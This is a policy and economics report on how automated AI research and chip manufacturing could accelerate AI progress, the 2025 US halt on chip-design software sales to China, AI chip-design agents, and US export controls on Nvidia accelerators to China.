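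Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises the related objection that some steps have to follow others, even with unlimited researchers and equipment. He imagines a robot factory that can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it adds, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and build on the results. The number of researchers a project can use at once depends on tools for dividing and recombining the work, such as simulators that let many teams test changes at the same time.

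If those tools improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual model still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

This seriously challenges any estimate based on Moore's law. Research effort in Bloom and colleagues' data grew by about 6.8% a year, which gave companies decades to learn how to organise larger teams. AI computing power is growing far faster, and a workforce of AI researchers running on it could grow just as quickly. Historical data are therefore a poor guide to how well chip companies could use so many researchers. Trammell expects AI workers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share records and start with identical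 knowledge. He still thinks automation will probably cause a technological explosion, so his argument mainly casts doubt on forecasts of when it will happen.

Other economists find that bottlenecks do not prevent very fast growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one speeds up the others, along with economic growth that pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result means only that growth becomes very fast before the model stops being realistic. In chipmaking, AI may not take over tasks quickly enough, because the remaining tasks include running factories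 and physical experiments.

### Physical limits

Even a strong feedback loop must end when chips can't get much better. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold in total if chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, estimates that the energy efficiency of today's kind of chip could improve a further 50- to 1,000-fold. Transistors have less room to shrink, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that miniaturisation will stop by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres.

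A 100-fold improvement is about 6.6 doublings. In the accelerating case above, with no minimum time per generation, these would take about seven years instead of 13, and the growth rate would end up 6.3 times (100^0.4) as high as it began. In practice, the growth rate would fall well before then, because discoveries become much harder to find near a limit. The chip technology loop could therefore bring progress forward by several years within the current paradigm, but to go much further, AI would have to invent a new kind of chip and the factories to make it.

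Forethought estimates that software has far more room to improve, though these estimates are also much less certain. It assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10^29 operations, whereas a human brain uses about 10^24 in learning. AI training would therefore have to become 10^5 times more efficient to match human learning, and Forethought guesses that a further 10^7-fold improvement might be possible.

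The three loops could combine in several ways. In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip technology are not enough by themselves, and progress accelerates slowly as robots build more factories. In its bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about 1,000-fold, then stalls until hardware catches up. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking. The rapid scenario is the best argument against treating today's manufacturing times as fixed, but it requires a very large gain from software first.

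### Estimates from 2026

Recent work has focused on software. Chan and colleagues give the reason that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. They cite new estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and some of the evidence is indirect.

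In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% since companies introduced coding agents. The loop is therefore still too weak, although they find it is getting stronger. Their result is compatible with the higher estimates of r because those describe a future where AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure AI that assists people.

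Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower, financial loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which AI companies spend on more chips to train better AI. This already happens and doesn't require robots. For example, customers have paid deposits to reserve Micron's memory, and those deposits help the company build new plants. But people still do most of the work, so the loop can go no faster than they can build factories.

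On these estimates, the chip technology loop looks more like the second stage of an explosion than its start, because software can improve several times in the time it takes to manufacture one generation of chips. Hardware would matter most if a shortage of compute held back software progress or if software approached its own limits.

### Who would gain power

Which loop dominates would affect who controls advanced AI. If software is enough, a developer can improve its AI on chips it already has, without new supplies from TSMC, ASML or the memory makers. Forethought expects a software-driven intelligence explosion to begin in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and most of the leading developers. Power could then become concentrated in one country or even one company.

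Faster progress is dangerous because it magnifies small leads. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a company six months behind the leader has about a third as much. If progress became ten times faster for both, a company six months behind would have only 1/100,000 as much. Ord therefore thinks self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might act first to prevent it.

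The lead might not last, since competitors could copy the leader's methods or catch up once the leader reached a limit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close to controlling most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a temporary lead could be enough if the leader used it to do something others could not reverse.

If progress also needs better chips, the leader depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought argues that this would distribute power more widely, because the owners of the supply chain could influence how fast AI improves. The delays would also give other companies and governments more time to respond.

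The effect may be weaker than Forethought suggests because the supply chain, though it spans many countries, relies on very few firms for EUV machines, leading accelerators and high-bandwidth memory. These firms could bargain with an AI developer, but they would gain much more influence than countries and companies outside the chain. The largest AI companies have also reserved much of the future supply of memory, so a hardware loop might strengthen the firms that already lead. If software progress came first, the winner might have a large advantage before it needed new chips.

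A loop that also required many new factories would involve mining, construction and energy, and would spread power most widely. Forethought thinks countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would then play a larger part. It adds that this might generally favour authoritarian governments over democracies, so spreading power more widely would not necessarily be safer.

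## The 2025 US halt on sales of chip-design software to China

If AI progress depends on better chips, a government that controls one step in making them can slow AI progress in other countries. In May 2025 the United States used its control over chip-design software this way, requiring the three leading suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to obtain a licence before selling to anyone in China. It withdrew the requirement 40 days later, too soon to test how long Chinese chip designers could manage without the software. The same companies now sell AI agents that operate their tools, which may change how much a future halt would harm Chinese chip designers.

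### The letters of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, wrote to Cadence on 23 May. According to Cadence's regulatory filing, quoted by TipRanks, the company now needed a licence to export or transfer design software and related technology if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" that the products would end up in military use.

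Siemens confirmed that the government had contacted it on the same day, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). Synopsys (2025) received its letter six days later. It had reaffirmed its forecast for the year the day before. Its managers had told analysts that they had heard nothing from BIS, according to Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice*.

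BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that certain sales now require a licence and binds it like any other export rule. Such letters usually concern particular customers. In November 2021, for example, BIS sent Cadence one about one Chinese buyer, Central South CAD Center, which it suspected of acting for a military university, according to a Department of Justice court document. In 2025 BIS treated all of China as the risk. The law firm Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) calls this a novel use of the tool, though BIS had taken a similar step against one of Nvidia's chips that April.

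The companies could still apply for licences. Synopsys nevertheless stopped selling in China while the scope of the rule was unclear, according to Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025). Chinese customers could keep using software already installed on their own computers, as Kirkland explains, but the suppliers could no longer provide updates, patches or other services. Customers could therefore continue with half-finished designs, but the harm would have grown with time because they could not get help with faults in the software or new versions for newer manufacturing processes.

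### What the halt cost and how it ended

Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts, and its shares lost more than 10% in two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Cadence left its forecast unchanged. China provided about 12% of Synopsys's revenue. If the company had lost all of that for the 34 days its letter was in force, the loss would have been:

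12% × 34 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.1% of a year's revenue

The fall in the share price was so much larger because investors feared the loss would last. Some sales may only have been delayed, but the damage also continued after the halt ended. In September 2025 Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China, one of several reasons it gave for disappointing results.

The United States imposed the halt in response to China's slow approval of exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). American officials thought the delays broke the spirit of the two countries' Geneva trade truce. Talks in London in June did not immediately end the halt, but on 2 July BIS withdrew the letters with immediate effect. Synopsys began restoring its customers' access (Synopsys,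 2025), and Siemens resumed sales and support, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). Synopsys and Cadence shares each rose by as much as 6% the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025).

The official reason for the letters was the risk of military use, which can hardly have disappeared in 40 days. Trivium China's account fits the sequence of events much better. Chinese chip companies had reason to conclude that their access to the software depended on the state of trade talks, and that being a civilian business would not protect them.

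The July decision removed only the requirement that BIS had added in May. Suppliers still needed a licence to sell to organisations on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Less than four weeks later, BIS (2025) fined Cadence $95 million for selling design products and technology to listed Chinese organisations linked to military supercomputers. One buyer was Central South CAD Center, which was involved in 56 violations between 2015 and 2020, according to a BIS order.

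A narrower control, dating from 2022, requires a licence for software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. TSMC uses these transistors in its N2 process and in A14, which will follow it. The general permission to sell therefore does not cover software for the most advanced designs. BIS can also send new letters without a public consultation, so it could repeat the 2025 halt within days.

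### Why chip designers cannot quickly change tools

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together have more than 70% of China's market for design software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). They have roughly three-quarters of the world market. A Chinese company that lost access to one would gain little by turning to another, since BIS had written to all three.

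Smaller suppliers find it hard to replace the larger ones because design software has to work with each foundry's manufacturing processes. A foundry describes each process in a process design kit (PDK), a set of confidential files that cover how the transistors behave, how close together wires may run, and much else. The foundry and the software company work together for months to make sure a tool interprets the kit correctly. Synopsys, for example, works with TSMC to develop design flows and methods for final checks, according to Evertiq's *Synopsys, TSMC partner to accelerate AI systems innovation* (2026). A new supplier can't begin this work without the foundry's cooperation.

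The final checks before tape-out, called sign-off, are the hardest part to replace. Engineers use them to confirm that the layout obeys the factory's rules, matches the intended circuit and will run at the planned speed. A small error here can be very expensive. At 1.6 GHz, the clock rate Verkor set for its VerCore processor, every signal has 625 picoseconds to arrive. Suppose a sign-off tool estimates that the slowest signal takes 610 picoseconds, so the design passes. If the tool underestimates delays by 5%, the true figure is:

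610 × 1.05 ≈ 640 picoseconds

The manufactured chip would then not work at its intended speed, and the company might have to pay for a re-spin. The established suppliers have spent decades comparing their tools' estimates with measurements from finished chips, and a customer has little reason to be the first to trust a tool without that record.

Design teams also spend years getting used to one supplier's commands and write thousands of lines of scripts that depend on them. A team that changes tools halfway through a project may have to redo finished work, so teams usually change tools between projects and one step at a time.

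### Chinese design software

Chinese suppliers have had a strong incentive to close the gap since long before 2025. The best known, Empyrean, was founded in Beijing in 2009 and is strongest in software for display panels and analogue chips, which handle continuously varying signals. AI accelerators are almost entirely digital. The United States added Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024, making it harder for the company to buy American technology. In 2023 Huawei announced that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, several generations behind the most advanced processes of the time.

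These efforts had not produced a full replacement by the time of the halt. When it ended, Tom's Hardware judged the American and German tools far more versatile than anything developed in China. Market shares support this judgment, since all other suppliers, Chinese and foreign, together had less than 30% of China's market.

Even so, a Chinese supplier's prospects depend heavily on where the customer plans to make the chip. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has strong reasons to share its process data with Empyrean and help test its tools, while TSMC has much less reason to. China can therefore replace foreign software most easily for chips made by its own foundries, whose processes are less advanced than TSMC's.

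### What the same companies sell in 2026

The established suppliers now want customers to let AI agents operate their tools. Synopsys calls its agents AgentEngineer and the platform that coordinates them Autopilot. It gives the agents a shared memory, reusable instructions and controlled access to a customer's design data, and lets customers connect models from other companies, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys announced seven specialised agents in September 2026 and planned to make the platform generally available by the end of the year.

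Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Showcases Comprehensive Autonomous Engineering Workflows from Silicon to Systems* describes a Synopsys agent that manages verification. The agent reads the specification, the design and the existing tests, draws up a test plan, and has other agents run the tests until they have covered enough of the design. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Agentic AI Chip Design with AMD and Microsoft* describes two other systems, which Synopsys developed with Microsoft to trace the causes of failed tests and tune the physical layout.

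Cadence's closest equivalent is ChipStack, an agent that writes and verifies RTL. A related product, InnoStack, handles physical design and sign-off. According to Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*, both run Cadence programs that engineers have long operated themselves. The results in the table are the companies' own sales claims, except for Socionext's forecast.

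| Agent | Established tools it runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, verification | Synopsys's verification tools | Up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage |
| Synopsys, debugging | Synopsys's verification tools | 25–40% less debugging time in early evaluations |
| Synopsys, layout | Fusion Compiler, for synthesis and layout | "Improved" results, without a figure |
| Cadence ChipStack | Xcelium for simulation, Jasper for formal proof | Over 40 times faster; five weeks cut to less than a day |
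| Cadence InnoStack | Cadence's layout and sign-off tools | Up to five times the productivity, as expected by the chip company Socionext |

The largest figures are hard to believe as averages. If verification takes a year, a 50-fold speedup would finish it in about a week. Synopsys demonstrated that result at a trade conference, and its claim was "up to" 50-fold, so other results were lower. Cadence's figure describes how Nvidia's engineers will use ChipStack, so it is partly a forecast. Socionext was still introducing InnoStack when it gave its estimate, and AMD was still evaluating the Synopsys systems. Silicon Labs, which makes low-power chips, reports that a Cadence debugging agent has already sped up its work, but does not say by how much.

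The claim for the debugging agent is the most plausible, and it would still be useful. If verification takes 12 months of a two-year project and debugging takes 40% of that, or 4.8 months, cutting debugging time by 25–40% would save 1.2 to 1.9 months.

### Models trained on the tools

The newest products are AI models trained to use one supplier's software. In September 2026 Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a version of OpenAI's models specialised in running Synopsys's tools, interpreting the results and improving the design. According to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, OpenAI licenses the tools to develop the model, and the two companies share the revenue. Customers will buy the model, computing power and software licences as a bundle that runs on computers OpenAI provides. The companies promise not to train the model on customers' designs. When they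 announced it, they had begun early work with some chip companies but had not given a launch date.

Cadence is building its own models, called Maestro. Like AlphaChip, they learn by reinforcement, but Cadence judges their work with its engineering software instead of a rough score. Cadence claims up to 30% better results than an unnamed general-purpose model, using as little as a fifth of the tokens (Design & Reuse, *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio*). Selected customers were to get early access in the last quarter of 2026, and they can run Maestro on their own machines and train it further on their own designs (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*).

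TSMC's AI Design Kit, which begins with A14, adds guidelines and methods to the usual process design kit (PDK) in a form that an AI agent can use directly. *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips* (Faisal, 2026) describes a TSMC demonstration in which an agent such as InnoStack or its Synopsys counterpart does the layout work. TSMC suggests that the kit could shorten a design cycle from 18 months to 12, which Faisal calls unproven. If it did, a company using the kit could complete three designs in three years instead of two.

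### Whether agents weaken or strengthen the leverage

Agents could make a future halt less effective by giving designers alternatives. Verkor's Design Conductor produced its processor layouts with free software, and general-purpose models are improving quickly at this work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved existing RISC-V processor designs. AI also writes software well, so a Chinese company could use agents to build new design tools or convert old scripts to a different supplier's commands. Retraining staff would matter less because an agent can learn a tool from its manual.

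This argument is strongest for the early stages of design. Simulating RTL requires no secret data from a foundry, and anyone can compare a new simulator's results with those of an established one. The argument is much weaker for sign-off. An agent can write a program that estimates signal delays, but it can't deduce how a foundry's transistors behave without the PDK and measurements from finished chips. Claude ran into this obstacle in the *CHIA* experiment, where most of its changes did not help in a commercial process whose timing data it could not see.

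The opposite argument is that agents make the established tools more valuable, because somebody has to use those tools to check what the agents produce. An agent may try hundreds of versions of a circuit where an engineer would try five, and each one needs simulation and timing analysis. GPT-Synopsys is good evidence for this. OpenAI has some of the world's best coding models and has designed its own chip, yet it chose to license Synopsys's tools. It may also have wanted access to Synopsys's customers, so the deal does not prove that it was unable to build replacements. But OpenAI would have had less reason to sign a multi-year agreement if it thought the tools would soon be easy to copy.

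Both arguments can be right about different chips. Agents probably increase dependence on the established suppliers for advanced accelerators made by TSMC, because TSMC's own kit for agents works with Cadence's and Synopsys's products. But they should help Chinese toolmakers catch up on chips made in China, where the foundry can share its data with them. A halt would then most hurt Chinese companies that still design chips for foreign factories, and each new halt would give them another reason to switch to Chinese software.

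The effect of another halt would also depend on how suppliers deliver the new products. In 2025, installed copies kept working, which gave Chinese designers time. GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI's infrastructure, so a customer that lost access could not keep using it. However, OpenAI has not offered its models in mainland China, so Chinese designers are unlikely to become dependent on GPT-Synopsys. The United States could not threaten to withdraw it in trade talks, although Chinese companies would be at a disadvantage without it. Maestro is closer to the older software, because a Chinese customer with a copy on its own machines could probably keep using it during a halt, but without Cadence's updates.

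## US controls on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China, and China's reply

The United States has restricted sales of AI accelerators to China since October 2022, while its halt on chip-design software lasted 40 days. By late 2026 China was blocking many of the same chips. US rules had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese companies since January. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. Later that month Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping them.

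### How a performance threshold works

BIS mostly controls accelerators by what they can do, not by name. Any chip above a set limit needs a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H200 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. A seller therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed for a different number format.

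In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600. Nvidia only had to get below one of the two limits, so it slowed the links to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the much faster H100 to make the H800. Slower links hinder training because the chips that share a large model constantly exchange results, but engineers can work around them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

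The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by requiring a licence for any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its links to other chips. The rule also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without this limit, a company could have split an H100 into four smaller chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each, below the 4,800 threshold. Each chip would still have a density of about 19 (15,800 ÷ 814), above the rule's limit of 5.92 for smaller chips.

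A lower tier of control began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
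| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

### Why the H20 was better than its score

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 20% more memory bandwidth, which the 2023 limits did not cover. The extra bandwidth helps with decode, in which the chip rereads the model's parameters for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. For one user, the most that each chip could produce is:

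- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

The H20 is much slower than the H100 in prefill, where arithmetic speed is the limit. Processing a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 2 × 70 billion × 8,000, or 1.1 × 10^15, operations. At full speed, this takes the H20 nearly four seconds and the H100 about 0.6 seconds.

The H20 lost some of its advantage when it served many users at once, because it then read the parameters only once for all of them. It was still a strong chip for inference. It was also more useful for training than one would expect from its score, because developers now train reasoning models partly by having them write huge numbers of trial answers.

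BIS responded in April 2025 with an "is informed" letter, the same tool it used against the design-software companies a month later. The letter required Nvidia to get a licence before selling China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration promised licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return.

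By then the Chinese government was the obstacle to sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied building any backdoors. It sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is just under the TPP limit at about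 20,900. Policymakers therefore seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to include them.

The conditions were demanding. An exporter had to certify that:

- sales to China would not delay any order from a US customer or divert foundry capacity from US users
- total shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of its shipments to US customers
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely
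- an independent laboratory in the United States would test samples of each shipment

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covered only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore had to import the chips into the United States first, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them. Importing the chips first probably also has a legal purpose, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

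### How many H200s reached China

Press reports at the end of 2025 put Chinese orders for the H200 at more than 2 million. Far fewer got through.

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Orders reported at the end of 2025 | More than 2 million |
| US allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 for each of 10 companies | Up to 1 million |
| In Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
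| Deliveries to each of several large companies | About 10,000 |

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips over the next few weeks (Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)). Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). This is consistent with the stockpile of chips in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. Those chips had already cleared US controls, so only Beijing was holding them up.

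The figure of 600,000 comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $27,000 each, a price reported in the press, that is roughly 90,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the 600,000 chips, or perhaps the sources exaggerated.

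If the figure is right, 3.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, six in each H200, were unused in a year of shortage. That is about as many as Nvidia's Rubin racks consumed in six months at the December rate. Nvidia could not have used these stacks in Rubin, which needs a newer kind of memory, but other companies could have used the finished chips.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's refusal to admit the chips would be enough to explain the halt, but US politics may also have contributed. Kress had just replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese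 executive, and the company set up a board committee on national security that same day. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

In early December 2026, US rules still permitted H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia had no plans to sell any there. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips, and the rules limited the performance of each chip rather than the total. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card had a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000, 3 million of them would have the same combined TPP as about 380,000 H200s, though their slower memory and links would make them much less useful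 for training a large model.

### The case for controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. He thought smugglers might move tens of thousands, but hardly millions, so well-enforced controls could keep China from building such AI at the same time as the United States and using it for military advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei also has a commercial interest in the policy.

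The best evidence that the controls restrict Chinese AI comes from Chinese companies that buy chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. Companies would not pay such prices if Chinese accelerators worked as well for them. But Beijing's import limits now explain much of the H200 premium, so the price does not measure the effect of US policy alone.

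The number of chips also matters for training. The first section's example, a run as large as Grok 4's, took 58,000 chips 100 days. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H200s would take 580 days, well past Epoch AI's limit of about nine months for a worthwhile run. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could do ten such runs at once.

There is less public evidence on military use. Cadence has admitted selling to organisations linked to Chinese military supercomputers, which shows that China's armed forces seek American chip technology through buyers that appear civilian. But a military can do a great deal with a few thousand chips, so controls are better suited to slowing the development of the largest civilian models than to keeping AI out of weapons.

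### The case for sales

Huang was the best-known opponent of the controls. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips stay dependent on its CUDA software, and that if they cannot buy them, they will build up a Chinese supplier's software and give that supplier the revenue to improve its chips. Kessler defended the H200 decision on similar grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

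Huang's strongest evidence is Nvidia's own decline. He said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The fall took three years, and Chinese companies such as Huawei gained from it.

Events in 2026 considerably weaken Huang's argument. Once Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing rationed it, reportedly letting companies have limited numbers for training while pressing them to use Chinese processors for inference. Under that policy, American chips meet the demand that Chinese chips cannot yet meet, and domestic suppliers keep the rest of the market. Because demand in China exceeded supply, more H200s would have taken few sales from Chinese chipmakers and would mostly have added to the country's total computing power. Huang's argument would be stronger if Chinese chipmakers had unsold stock, or if Beijing let companies choose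 freely.

The revenue at stake is also modest for Nvidia. Its $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China made up about 2% of the quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue. In a shortage, Nvidia could sell much of the same factory output elsewhere. The H200 halt does not affect the RTX Pro orders, which are worth far more.

American officials also disagreed with each other. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. When BIS tightened the rules in November, its announcement named the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors, which is unusual (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

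### Smuggling and data centers abroad

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is wide because analysts have to infer the total from court cases, online listings and traders' claims. The chips are spread among many buyers, often in small clusters. If one developer had 140,000 of them, that would be enough for two runs of the size in the example.

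Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company could rent them in another country. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, called this "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, and the House passed his bill to close the gap.

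The two routes can overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*). The executive whose ties to Huang drew scrutiny used to lead Megaspeed.

BIS acted on remote access in November 2026, in a rule that took effect on the 19th. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to give companies headquartered in China, or their subsidiaries, more than 12 million TPP in total. For H200s that is:

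12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

With 760 chips, the example run would take about 21 years, so the limit effectively rules out frontier training. Data centers that exchange work over a network count as one, which makes it hard to split a training run among several sites. Inference is easier to split because each group of chips can process requests independently, so a Chinese company might still serve customers from many small, unconnected data centers.

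Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists further changes. Unless the recipient belongs to a qualifying American company, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

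The rule also affects chip design. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. The rule limits how foundries can overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese startup could use AI agents to design an accelerator quickly and cheaply, but TSMC might still be unable to make it.

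### Checking where a chip is

Several bills in Congress would tighten enforcement, including a Senate proposal to have the Commerce Department track AI chips after export. The usual technical suggestion is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

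maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't send it faster than light. A reply within 3 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

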